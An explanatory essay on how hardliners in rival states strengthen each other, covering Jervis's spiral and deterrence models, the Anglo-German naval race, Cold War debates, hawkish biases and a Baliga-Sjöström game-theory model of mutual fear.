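# How hardliners in rival states strengthen one another: the spiral model, four conflicts and the AI race

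## The spiral model and the deterrence model

Hardliners, or hawks, are the politicians, officials, officers and commentators who favour threats and force over concessions against a rival state. Moderates, or doves, favour negotiation and concessions, at least as a first step. Hardliners in two rival states oppose one another, but each group's actions can strengthen the other at home. A threat from one state gives hawks in the other an argument against their own moderates, and the tougher policy that follows gives hawks in the first state the same kind of argument. This process can be called the hardliner feedback loop.

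The idea builds on an older theory that treats each state as a single actor, which the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). The book's third chapter contrasts two models of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, threats frighten or anger a rival that wanted little, and its reaction provokes further threats. In the deterrence model, concessions persuade an aggressor that its rival is weak, so it demands more. Much of the argument between hawks and doves is about which model fits a particular rival.

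### The security dilemma

No higher authority enforces agreements between states. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated the problem with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who trap the stag together all eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, that hunter eats a little and the others get nothing. Everyone likes the stag best, but a hunter who doubts the others will go for the rabbit, and voicing that doubt makes the others doubt too. States that would all prefer to disarm together may likewise arm if they doubt one another, since the worst position is to be the only one without weapons.

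States also face a problem that the hunters do not, called the security dilemma. Much of what one state does to be safe makes other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows or move to a quieter district without endangering anyone else. But a navy large enough to guard a country's shipping lanes can also raid foreign coasts, stop foreign trade and cut off colonies, whatever the country intends. In a passage from the 1976 book that the NonZero Newsletter quotes, Jervis wrote that states seeking the means to defend themselves get "too much and too little": too much because they can now attack, and too little because other states arm in response.

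The dilemma is more severe for some states than for others. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had made its aims clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it could protect itself only by threatening or harming its neighbours. A state that can survive being cheated has time to find out what a rival wants, and its restraint gives the rival less to fear.

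### How a spiral builds

Suppose state A wants only to keep what it has. It builds weapons or issues a threat so that state B will leave it alone. B cannot see A's motive, so it takes this as a sign of hostile plans and arms or threatens in reply. A is sure that its own aims are plainly defensive and assumes that B knows this. A therefore rules out fear as B's reason for arming and concludes that B means to attack. It adds more weapons, which B again takes as a sign of hostile plans.

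Jervis found this reasoning in a 1949 US Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By that logic, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of Soviet aggression. Jervis thought that tension later eased partly because most American decision makers came to accept that Moscow might really fear an American attack.

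The idea of a spiral is older than Jervis's book. In an earlier article, *Hypotheses on Misperception*, he traced it partly to the mathematical theories of L. F. Richardson, who described arms races as a process in which each side builds up arms in response to the other. Jervis added an account of the mistaken inference that keeps the process going.

*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a handout from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's course on American foreign policy on MIT OpenCourseWare, lists three explanations for why governments make that inference. The first is psychological. People underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, attribute it to circumstances, and assume that the other side sees it the same way. The second is nationalism. Schoolbooks and public speeches leave out the injuries that a country has done to others, so its citizens hear foreign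 grievances as unprovoked malice. The third is a mistaken belief that states tend to give way to a threatening power ("bandwagon"), when they more often resist it ("balance"). In each case the government assumes the rival is bluffing and will back down if challenged. When the rival does not back down, the government concludes that the first punishment was too mild.

### Munich and the opposite mistake

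The deterrence model describes the opposite error, in which a state makes concessions expecting them to improve the other side's behaviour, but they make it worse. The standard example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer for general readers, gives the usual reading, which is that Chamberlain thought the compromise would satisfy Hitler, but it convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight for its allies.

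The MIT OpenCourseWare handout points out that the deterrence model involves two mistakes, while the spiral model involves one. The conceding state wrongly expects gratitude or at least calm. The aggressor then wrongly assumes that later warnings are empty too, and goes too far. Britain promised in 1939 to defend Poland, but Germany invaded anyway.

The two models imply opposite policies. Conciliation is safer than threats when the danger is a spiral, and the reverse is true when it is a failure of deterrence. Good Authority sums up Jervis's answer as "it depends", and it depends on the other side's intentions. A state that is content with the status quo will probably accept a fair compromise and will react badly to a threat. A revisionist state, which wants to change the existing order by force, will take the compromise as weakness, and only firmness will hold it back.

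But governments often cannot tell the two kinds of state apart, because a frightened state and an ambitious one may buy the same weapons. Good Authority recommends looking for signals that are costly to send, and suggests that Chamberlain should have given more weight to Hitler's rearmament and expansionist speeches. The speeches are better evidence than the rearmament, since a state that fears attack rearms too. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests also affect which signs of a rival's intentions people find credible, so that a country's leaders and its intelligence services may judge the same rival by different evidence.

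Errors in both directions have done harm. Jervis suggested that France's desire for a great deal of security after the First World War may have caused needless hostility from Germany in the 1920s. Britain made the opposite error in the 1930s, when its leaders were ready to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. Knowing about the security dilemma did not prevent this error, and may have made it easier for them to mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear.

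Van Evera's course handout breaks the question of intentions into conditions that a government can examine one at a time:

- **Is the other state an aggressor, and does it know that it is?** A knowing aggressor is probing to find out whether its rival has seen through it, and will take any concession as weakness. Some aggressors forget each act of aggression as soon as they have committed it, and with these conciliation may be safer. The handout's example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II.
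- **Are its claims legitimate, and does it believe that they are?** Giving in to an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent. If the claimant sincerely thinks itself in the right, though, standing firm becomes more dangerous.
- **How strong is it?** A strong state is more likely to conclude that its threats produced the concession. A weak one can more easily believe that the justice of its case did.
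- **Would the concession make further gains easier?** Some resources add to the power of whoever takes them, and appetite then grows with the ability to eat.

By these tests, conciliation was a poor choice at Munich. Hitler knew what he wanted, Germany was strong, and the Sudetenland contained many of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications. Most disputes are less clear. The handout also allows for cases in which threats and concessions would both work, and cases in which neither would.

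### Three kinds of spiral

In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complained that Jervis had never spelled out the elements of a spiral and that this had hurt research. He classified spirals by their causes, because different causes need different remedies.

Some spirals come from real security competition. A state knows that its measures threaten others and expects a hostile reply, but sees no other way to be safe. Such a spiral involves no misunderstanding, and Van Evera calls it a tragedy.

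Others come from the false belief that threats bring compliance. A government that believes this threatens another state on purpose and is surprised when it resists. Van Evera lists Wilhelm II, the American air force general Curtis LeMay and Japan's wartime leader Tojo among those who held this belief. The remedy is to learn how often states resist threats.

A spiral can also start when a government misunderstands the other side's interests and unintentionally harms them. In 1950, during the Korean War, American forces advanced towards the Yalu river on the Chinese border, and Washington failed to see that China had a vital interest in keeping them away. Van Evera's remedy for this kind of spiral is an honest history of one's own conduct and closer study of how the other side sees things.

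He prefers to reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts caused by misperception, and to call the tragic kind "security dilemma" conflicts. The distinction matters in practice because better information can end a conflict based on a mistake, but two states that understand each other perfectly may still be unable to make themselves safe without endangering each other.

### The British-German naval race, 1898 to 1912

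The naval race before the First World War is often used to illustrate the spiral model, and it shows how hard real cases are to classify. In 1897 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German Imperial Naval Office, called Britain Germany's "most dangerous enemy", a quotation that the military-history site Weapons and Warfare takes from the historian Steinberg. The German parliament, the Reichstag, passed his first navy law in 1898 and a larger one in 1900. The historian Dirk Bönker explains in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) that Tirpitz planned to build two large warships for every three British ones. That would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz reasoned that the threat would let Germany make Britain accept it as an equal world power.

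Another entry in 1914-1918-online adds that the fleet was meant to make Germany attractive to Britain as an ally. It had the opposite effect. Britain reached an understanding with France in 1904, and by 1907 the two had joined with Russia in the Triple Entente. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it devalued the ships Germany had already built. Germany adopted the new type in its 1906 navy law, which provided for three large ships a year, and raised the number to four in its 1908 law.

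Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (2010) reconstructs the British naval scare of 1909 from the files of the Admiralty, the ministry in charge of the Royal Navy. Late in 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that German shipyards already had contracts, and were gathering materials, for battleships not due to start until April 1909. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but now feared 17 and thought 21 possible, against 18 for Britain. George Wyndham, an opposition member of parliament, supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and in March 1909 the government announced four new dreadnoughts at once and four more if needed. According to *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a history by the campaign site Arming All Sides, the naval budget rose by £2,823,200, and in July the House of Commons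 approved the extra four ships by 290 votes to 98. In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, three fewer than the Admiralty had expected before the scare.

Seligmann shows that the reports were largely true. Tirpitz admitted in the Reichstag in March 1909 that he had promised two of the contracts early. He said that he had done so to get a better price, that one yard had started work early to avoid dismissing workmen, and that he expected delivery no sooner than planned. The ships did not enter service early. The Admiralty had assumed that an early start meant an early finish, and it had overestimated how fast German yards could build, partly because it knew little about their delays in getting armour plate. British officials had caught Tirpitz doing what he had previously denied, so they no longer believed his assurances, even the correct ones. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's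 professional head, wrote, "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!" Seligmann thinks these men were more likely prudent than paranoid. That fits the spiral model well, since it requires only cautious people who assume the worst.

The part that arms manufacturers played is easy to exaggerate. H. H. Mulliner managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made naval guns, and in May 1906 he warned the government that the German firm Krupp was greatly enlarging its gun factories. The files that Seligmann read suggest that Mulliner had a smaller role in the scare than Arming All Sides gives him. Arming All Sides presents him as the man behind it, and points to his expensive new plant standing idle and his meeting with ministers on 3 March 1909. But the Admiralty had known about Krupp's expansion since 1905, and a senior officer noted on Mulliner's letter that confirmation "from an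 unprejudiced source is desirable". Its main informants in 1909 were the attaché and Sir Trevor Dawson. Dawson, a former naval officer, did have a commercial interest, as he was a senior manager at Vickers, another arms firm that built warships. Outsiders could not assess this evidence. Hansard (1909) records that when a member of parliament asked in May 1909 about earlier warnings from Berlin, the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, replied that attachés' reports were confidential.

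Navy leagues kept the subject before the public in both countries. The German league was founded in 1898 and received government money, according to German History in Documents and Images. By April 1910 it had 1,031,339 members (Manawatu Standard, *German Navy League*, 1910). A year earlier, Admiral von Weber had called in a speech for a fleet so powerful that even the greatest sea power would run a serious risk in fighting Germany (Rangitikei Advocate, *German Navy League*, 1909). The British organisations were far smaller. Fleming (2016), in *The Imperial Maritime League*, counts 14,000 members of the Navy League in 1901 and perhaps 900 in the first year of the Imperial Maritime League, a more militant group that broke away in 1908. Both groups reached the public through newspapers and the opposition Unionist party. Before the January 1910 election, the Navy League told voters they were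 choosing between being a "patriot" and a "traitor".

Attempts to stop the race failed. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912, while Germany was preparing another navy law, and came back without an agreement. When Winston Churchill, the navy minister, proposed a year's pause in building, Tirpitz dismissed the idea, according to Arming All Sides, as "another dishonest British manoeuvre, like the Mulliner scare".

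Many historians object to describing this as a spiral between two states that merely wanted to be safe. As Bönker and other scholars of German policy stress, Germany meant its fleet for use against Britain from the start, and the British were right to be alarmed by its purpose. Jervis himself called the British position "half correct". The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about the German navy, but the British overlooked the threat that their own fleet posed to German trade and colonies in every quarrel. Historians of the Royal Navy raise a different doubt. Bönker notes that Britain built ships mainly in response to France and Russia until well after 1906, so the early German naval laws did not set off the quick response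 that the model describes.

The naval race therefore best fits Van Evera's account of a spiral driven by bandwagon beliefs, since Germany expected threats to bring compliance. British worst-case thinking added to the spiral after 1908. The race also partly supports the deterrence model, because Britain responded firmly and won. By Bönker's count, Britain entered the war in 1914 with 45 dreadnought-type ships built or under construction, compared with Germany's 26. But British firmness did not make Germany content. Losing the race fed a fear among German elites that their country was losing its place as a world power. Bönker considers that fear a necessary condition of Germany's gamble in the crisis of July 1914, although he does not think the race caused the decision for war.

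All of this treats Britain and Germany as if each were one person, but the records of 1909 show that both governments were divided. David Lloyd George and Churchill fought the larger building programme inside the British cabinet. The prime minister had chosen McKenna to keep naval spending down, but McKenna changed sides when he saw the intelligence. The junior admirals on the navy's governing board threatened to resign together if the cabinet ignored them. In Berlin, successive chancellors and most of the civilian foreign-policy elite wanted a deal with Britain, but Tirpitz was able to block it. The basic spiral model has no hardliners, because it treats each state as a single actor that becomes frightened, draws a conclusion and responds. Charles Glaser, in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), criticised Jervis's models partly because they leave out how one state's policy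 can shift the balance of power inside its rival.

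## How hardliners in rival states strengthen one another

In the spring of 1963, President John F. Kennedy told Norman Cousins, the editor of *Saturday Review*, that he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were in much the same political position at home. Cousins was helping with early talks on a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he recalled the conversation in *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972). Kennedy said that Khrushchev wanted to prevent a nuclear war, but that a "hard-line crowd" in Moscow treated every step in that direction as appeasement. Kennedy had similar problems in Washington. He said the lack of agreements between the two countries strengthened the hardliners in both, who "feed on one another". The historian Arthur Schlesinger (1999) gives the date in his *Foreword* to a memoir of the Cuban missile crisis.

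Khrushchev described similar troubles of his own to Cousins, who quotes him in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, an anniversary article. Khrushchev said the people who had wanted to keep Soviet missiles in Cuba worried less about the destruction of their country than about Chinese and Albanian communists calling them weak. He removed the missiles, and the Chinese and Albanians did call him a coward. His accusers were rival communists, not American hawks, but a deal with Washington had still become a liability for him within his own camp.

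Both accounts reached the public through Cousins, who campaigned for the test ban. Both leaders also had reason to present themselves as sensible men under pressure from extremists, since that excused their own delays and invited the other side to help. Kennedy's remark is therefore best read as a hypothesis, though he was well placed to form one. He claimed that hardliners cite one another's actions in their arguments and that they grow stronger by doing so. The first claim is much easier to check than the second.

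### The four-step test

A hardliner feedback loop has four steps:

1. Hardliners in state A threaten state B, in words or by an act such as a new weapons programme.
2. Hardliners in B cite the threat in arguments at home.
3. They gain power by citing it, in the form of votes, posts, budgets or control over a policy.
4. Hardliners in A cite B's tougher line in turn, and the process can begin again.

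Evidence of the original threat should show when it was made and who made it. The source matters because a moderate government can threaten a rival too. If moderates on both sides are frightening each other, the result is an ordinary spiral of the kind Jervis described, and hardliners have no special part in it. A researcher can usually find out what people quoted and when, because those who want to persuade the public make speeches, write articles and testify at budget hearings.

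It is far harder to show that hardliners gained power because of the threat, since they might have gained it anyway. A party that campaigns on a foreign threat may win because voters are unhappy about the price of bread. The case is stronger if the party's support rose soon after the threat appeared and had not been rising before. It is stronger still if support rose most among the people the threat most endangered, or if moderates who changed sides gave the threat as their reason in private papers. Each kind of evidence has gaps, so a good case uses more than one.

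Researchers must also check whether people in A cite B's hawks in return. If they don't, A may be influencing B, but there is no loop. B's hawks could benefit from A's threats for years while nobody in A paid attention to those hawks.

The British naval scare of 1909 passes most of this test. McKenna's change of sides is unusually good evidence that the German threat itself altered the outcome in Britain. The evidence that the scare then strengthened hardliners in Germany is weaker. Tirpitz cited the scare when he rejected a pause in building, but he had already been blocking a deal with Britain for years, so the scare probably gave him no new power.

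Hardliners can meet the test without cooperating, or even knowing that they are helping each other. Leaders who knowingly collude with a rival are a separate case.

### How a foreign threat becomes power at home

The most direct effect of a threat is to discredit the moderates' forecasts. Moderates usually defend restraint by predicting that the rival will reciprocate, and an ultimatum or a new missile makes that prediction look wrong. Hardliners risk less with their forecasts, because they can cite a rival's hostility as evidence of its character and its friendliness as evidence that pressure worked.

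A threat also makes a failed concession more damaging. If a leader makes a concession and the rival cheats, everyone can see the mistake and critics can readily call it appeasement, whereas few people ever learn what the country lost when a leader turns down a good offer. A more threatening rival makes cheating look both more likely and more dangerous, so a politician who privately wants a deal may decide to wait.

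Budgets and missions grow as well. Armed services get new equipment, weapons firms get orders and intelligence agencies get staff, so all of them have something to lose if tension falls and a reason to overstate the rival's strength. Glaser cites an American example from the historian Raymond Garthoff. Around 1970, supporters of the American programme to build MIRVs, missiles that each carry several warheads to separate targets, exaggerated Soviet progress on the same technology. Soviet officials saw the American missiles as an increased threat.

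Finally, hardliners can quote threats from the other country to support their case. One sentence is enough, and they can take it from the most alarming speaker, whether or not that person has any say over policy. Such statements can also spread far, as when Admiral von Weber's 1909 speech on the German fleet reached newspaper readers in New Zealand.

### Changing who wins the argument

In the basic spiral model, a state's military policy changes a rival's conduct through what the rival's leaders learn from it. In his 1992 article, Glaser proposed an alternative in which the policy strengthens one group in the rival's domestic debate and weakens another. The rival's conduct then changes because different people are deciding it, even if no individual has learned anything.

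The two accounts lead to different expectations. If the outcome depends on what leaders learn, reassurance fails unless it convinces them. If it depends on the balance between hawks and moderates, reassurance can work without convincing any hawks, as long as it helps moderates win. A hard line can also do damage even when the rival leader understands it perfectly. Khrushchev might have been certain that Kennedy wanted peace and still have lost ground to colleagues who said otherwise.

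A state's toughness does not always help its rival's hardliners. The rival's moderates can argue that the foreign build-up is a response to what their own government did earlier, and that the hawks have therefore made the country less safe. Glaser treats this as an exception and doubts that moderates can sustain the argument for long. Unless the other state soon answers their restraint with its own, they cannot show that their policy works.

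The same reasoning applies to American politics at the end of the Cold War. Washington may have softened its line because the Reagan and Bush administrations had learned that cooperation was preferable. Glaser thinks this explanation is probably partly right, but public opinion matters more to his argument. He argues that even if both administrations had still preferred intense competition with Moscow, changes in public opinion would have weakened the case for it and helped politicians who offered a more cooperative policy.

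Glaser also objects that Jervis's two models leave out states that are both greedy and insecure. By "greedy" he means wanting to expand for reasons other than safety. Such a state may see a concession as an opportunity and a threat as a danger, so a hawk and a dove who disagree about it can each be partly right. Some governments are also bad at checking the claims of their own armed forces and agencies. In 1992 Glaser called it difficult to say what the United States should do if hardliners regained power in Russia. He thought a more competitive US policy would probably backfire if Russian institutions were still poor at judging other countries' policies.

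A soft policy still isn't right in every case. A military policy does more than affect a rival's politics, and a state may need the weapons anyway. Glaser accepts that preparing to fight should come first in an extreme case, where the rival's misperceptions are so severe that war is unavoidable.

### Why hawks are persuasive

Common errors of judgment might explain why a threat helps hawks more than the facts justify. In *Hawkish Biases*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon (2009) went through a list of these errors and noticed that nearly all of them favour suspicion and force. They argue that when a leader listens to a hawkish adviser and a dovish one, these errors make the hawk's arguments more convincing than they deserve to be.

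People tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Even when told that the writers had not chosen which side to argue, readers took the essays as good evidence of their opinions. People do the opposite when someone they dislike does something good, and put it down to circumstances. Daniel Heradstveit found this pattern in interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. The pattern makes hawks seem right whether the enemy stands firm, which people put down to its character, or gives way, which they put down to its circumstances.

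People also value a proposal less when it comes from an opponent. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when experimenters attributed it to the Palestinians. In the same research, Jewish hawks similarly thought a proposal bad for Israel when they believed it came from Yitzhak Rabin's dovish government. Moderates who favour a deal may therefore face some of the distrust that people feel towards the enemy.

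Loss aversion makes concessions seem larger than they are. In one classroom experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted an average of $7.12 to part with it, while students without one valued it at $3.50. If governments think the same way, each will feel a ten per cent cut in its own arsenal more keenly than an equal cut in its rival's, so an even bargain will look unfair to both.

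Another error, pseudo-certainty, is to judge a two-stage decision as if the first stage were certain to happen. Kahneman and Renshon illustrate it with the Sinai peninsula, which Israel captured from Egypt in 1967 and agreed to return in 1978. Israeli hawks argued that the territory would be invaluable in another war. But the overall risk of defeat is the chance that war breaks out multiplied by the chance of losing it if it does. Suppose keeping the Sinai meant a 50 per cent chance of war and a 10 per cent chance of losing it, while returning the Sinai meant a 10 per cent chance of war and a 20 per cent chance of losing it. Returning the territory would cut the overall risk from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, even though Israel would be worse placed in any war. The hawks' argument sounded strong because they treated war as certain. The decades of peace that followed suggest they were wrong.

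The remaining items on the list are overconfidence, the belief that others can see one's good intentions, and a readiness to gamble to escape a certain loss. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that had nothing to do with war. Kahneman and Renshon say they found no deep reason for the pattern and that it has exceptions. They also concede that European politicians in the 1930s would have done better to blame Hitler's conduct on his character. In Hodder's *Willing to War*, an article for Harvard Magazine, Renshon said that biases were not the main explanation for decisions to go to war. If the biases are always present, they also cannot explain why hawks gain power in one year and not in another, and at most they make a threat more useful to hawks when one arrives.

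Governments usually make such decisions in groups, and a group might correct its members' mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments that compared individuals with groups on three biases: undervaluing a rival's proposals, readiness to gamble when facing losses, and assuming that others meant the harm they caused (the intentionality bias). Some groups had a leader and others decided as equals. The groups were as biased as individuals, and neither structure reduced the bias significantly. Diverse groups were no less biased than similar-minded ones, and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

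Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022). That weakens the hope that consultation alone will restrain leaders. But experimental groups have no elections to win or careers to protect, so the results don't show how bias combines with political interest in a real cabinet.

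In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was from details such as party, education and military service, combined with surveys of how people with similar backgrounds viewed the use of force. They then counted the decisions each meeting produced against adversaries, from verbal threats to military action.

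Hawkish advisers talked more about threats and violence, and doves talked more about diplomacy and the adversary's interests. The predicted number of hostile decisions per meeting rose from 0.125 to 0.406 between the lowest and highest values of adviser hawkishness. It rose only from 0.221 to 0.237 between the lowest and highest numbers of recent foreign challenges to the United States. The president's own hawkishness had no clear effect, though a sample of eight presidents is too small to rule one out.

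These results might only reflect presidents choosing advisers who agreed with them, or hawks speaking up in dangerous times. Jost and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing meetings under the same president and controlling for the topics on the agenda. They also found that advisers differed far more within administrations than between them. Some doubt remains, partly because a count of past disputes is a crude measure of how threatened officials felt. The study supports the part of the loop in which policy becomes tougher when hawks hold the posts and do the talking, but it does not test whether foreign threats put them there.

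### Thompson and Halliday on the Cold War

The English historian and peace campaigner E. P. Thompson went much further than Kennedy. In an essay on what he called "exterminism", written early in 1980, he argued that the Cold War had become a process in which the two blocs shaped each other. Each side's weapons, hostile ideology, internal security and control over its allies gave the other side grounds for more of the same. He called this reciprocity. He thought the conflict was by then "about itself", whatever had started it.

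Fred Halliday, a scholar of international relations, accepted that forces inside each bloc mattered but thought Thompson had missed the main point, that two different social and economic systems were competing and each side was trying to win. He thought the Soviet Union and the United States were less alike than Thompson's account implied, and that their differences helped cause the conflict. If he was right, the rivalry would end when the systems no longer differed. He believed the collapse of communist governments in 1989 had proved this, because the rivalry had ended in victory for one side rather than a truce between two similar establishments.

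Thompson replied in 1990 that he had never expected the systems to converge, or the Cold War to end in a negotiated truce except as a temporary step. He conceded that some critics had rightly objected to parts of his essay that made the process sound inevitable. He said he had written it before there was a mass peace movement to resist that process. Halliday doubted that the movement had achieved much. He pointed out that no NATO country had elected a government opposed to the new American missiles in Europe, and that the alliance had deployed them.

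The events of 1989 count against the strongest version of Thompson's argument. If the Cold War had existed only to serve the two establishments, it would be hard to explain why one of them lost its system altogether. The events are weaker evidence against the idea that hardliners on the two sides strengthened one another in a loop. The collapse ended the contest between systems, but it also removed the enemy whom hardliners on each side had been quoting, so less hostility would be expected afterwards on either account. Halliday's objection still allows that hardliners could make a genuine conflict worse, but it rules out treating their quotations as proof that there was no genuine conflict.

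### Three explanations that resemble a loop

Hardliners may gain power because the threat is real and they were right about it. In that case moderates who see the secret evidence should also change their minds, and a moderate government would have adopted much the same policy. The scholar William Taubman, for instance, argued that Khrushchev's belligerent policies justified American policy towards him. Opened archives can help settle such questions by showing what the rival was building and planning. If hawks exaggerated the danger, or kept citing estimates of it that their own intelligence services had corrected, the threat alone does not explain their success. Both explanations can also be true, since the threat may be real because hardliners in the other state have already won.

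A common cause can strengthen hardliners in both states without either group helping the other. An economic slump might do this, or a technology that seems to favour whoever attacks first. A common cause should strengthen both groups at about the same time, whereas if hardliners are strengthening one another, a move in one country comes before the reaction in the other. A common cause should also strengthen hardliners in similar countries outside the rivalry, so a comparison with neighbours is useful. Speeches alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, because hardliners who rose because of a slump will still talk about the enemy.

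Hardliners may also rise for purely domestic reasons, such as a split among their opponents or the ambitions of an army, and cite the foreign threat only afterwards. Glaser notes that the political scientist Jack Snyder traced the offensive war plans of the European powers before 1914 mainly to politics within each country, and only partly to the example of rivals. A policy that predates its justification is a sign of domestic causes. American plans to aim nuclear weapons at the other side's nuclear forces, known as counterforce, came before the Soviet build-up and had influential supporters in the US military. The build-up may have helped those supporters defend the policy later, but it cannot have been why they first adopted it.

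## A game-theory model of provocation and fear

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), the economists Baliga and Sjöström studied how a hardliner can push two governments into a confrontation that neither wants. They built on a simple game in which Jervis's two models are versions of the same contest. The game also shows how much conflict a few committed hawks can cause.

### The conflict game

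The model has two states, each with one decision maker, who may be a leader or the typical voter whose choice settles an election. Both decision makers choose at the same time whether to act hawkishly or dovishly. Acting hawkishly could mean buying weapons, sending troops into disputed land or voting for a hawkish party.

Three numbers determine what each player gets. A player who acts hawkishly loses *c*, an amount that differs from player to player and that the rival cannot see. A hawk who faces a dove also gains *m*, and a dove who faces a hawk loses *d*. If both act dovishly, each gets zero.

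| | Rival acts hawkishly | Rival acts dovishly |
|---|---|---|
| You act hawkishly | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| You act dovishly | −*d* | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival acts hawkishly. A hawkish player always pays *c* and gains *m* only if the rival is dovish, so hawkishness is worth *m*(1 − *p*) − *c* on average. Dovishness is worth −*dp*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of acting hawkishly:

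*m* − *c* + (*d* − *m*)*p*

A player acts hawkishly when *c* is below *m* + (*d* − *m*)*p*. Players whose cost is below both *m* and *d* are hawkish whatever they expect of the rival, and players whose cost is above both are always dovish. For everyone in between, the choice depends on *p*. A more threatening rival makes them tougher if *d* is larger than *m*, and makes them back down if *m* is larger than *d*.

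### How fear spreads

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) works through a version in which every cost within a range is equally likely. If costs run from 0 to 1, *m* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.8, a player acts hawkishly when *c* is below 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

A fifth of players have costs below 0.2 and are always hawkish. Another fifth have costs above 0.8 and are always dovish. The other three-fifths want to match their rival, like the hunters in Rousseau's story. Two such players could live in peace if each knew the other's cost.

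But they don't know it, and each has at least a 0.2 chance of facing a committed hawk. Setting *p* to 0.2 in the rule raises the cutoff to 0.32, so players with costs between 0.2 and 0.32 act hawkishly out of fear. Every player can work this out, and so expects at least 32 per cent of rivals to act hawkishly. That raises the cutoff to 0.392, then to about 0.435. The increases are 0.12, 0.072 and 0.043. Each is 0.6 times the one before, because any rise in *p* raises the cutoff by *d* − *m*, or 0.6, times as much. Added to the initial 0.2, the increases bring the cutoff towards a limit of 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.5.

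Half of all players therefore act hawkishly, although only a fifth, the committed hawks, would do so if they were certain the other side would act dovishly. The chance that both sides act dovishly is 25 per cent. It would be 64 per cent if only the committed hawks acted hawkishly.

The committed doves stop the process from going further. Since a fifth of players are always dovish, nobody can expect more than 80 per cent of rivals to be hawkish. This lowers the highest possible cutoff to 0.68, and repeating the reasoning lowers it to 0.608 and eventually to 0.5. Both chains of reasoning lead to the same cutoff, so the game has only one equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing alone.

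The result is sensitive to how much a dove could lose. If *d* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, each increase is 0.7 times the previous one and the limit rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If *d* reaches 1, there are no committed doves left and the limit is 1, so everybody acts hawkishly, even though four-fifths would prefer peace with a peaceful rival.

### When toughness makes the rival back down

Swapping the two numbers makes *m* 0.8 and *d* 0.2, so the gain from bullying a dove is large and the loss from giving way to a hawk is small. A player then acts hawkishly if *c* is below 0.8 − 0.6*p*, so a higher chance of meeting a hawk lowers the cutoff.

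If players were sure their rival was a dove, 80 per cent would be hawkish. But a fifth of rivals are always hawkish, and the fear of meeting one lowers the cost cutoff for being hawkish to 0.68. Players with costs between 0.68 and 0.8 therefore back down. Their caution makes it safer for others to be hawkish, so some of them switch, and the cutoff again settles at 0.5.

The share of hawks happens to be the same in both versions, but a new threat has opposite effects. If a player comes to believe that the chance of a hawkish rival has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, the player's cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.62 with the original numbers, but falls from 0.5 to 0.38 with the numbers swapped. Economists call hawkish actions strategic complements when toughness on one side makes toughness more attractive to the other (*d* larger than *m*), and strategic substitutes when it makes the other side more likely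 to back down (*m* larger than *d*).

In the lecture slides *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, Baliga (2023) matches the two versions to the usual accounts of the world wars. Complements fit the view that the First World War was an unwanted spiral, and substitutes fit the view that the Second was a failure to deter Hitler. In the game's terms, hawks and doves disagree about whether the rival's fear of being caught off guard is stronger than its hope of gain.

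Which version applies depends partly on how damaging a war would be. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two states that can each claim more of a disputed territory. If only one makes a claim, the other can concede or fight. When war would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, actions are strategic complements. This follows partly from the assumption that each extra piece of land is worth less than the last, so losing land hurts a state more than gaining the same amount helps it.

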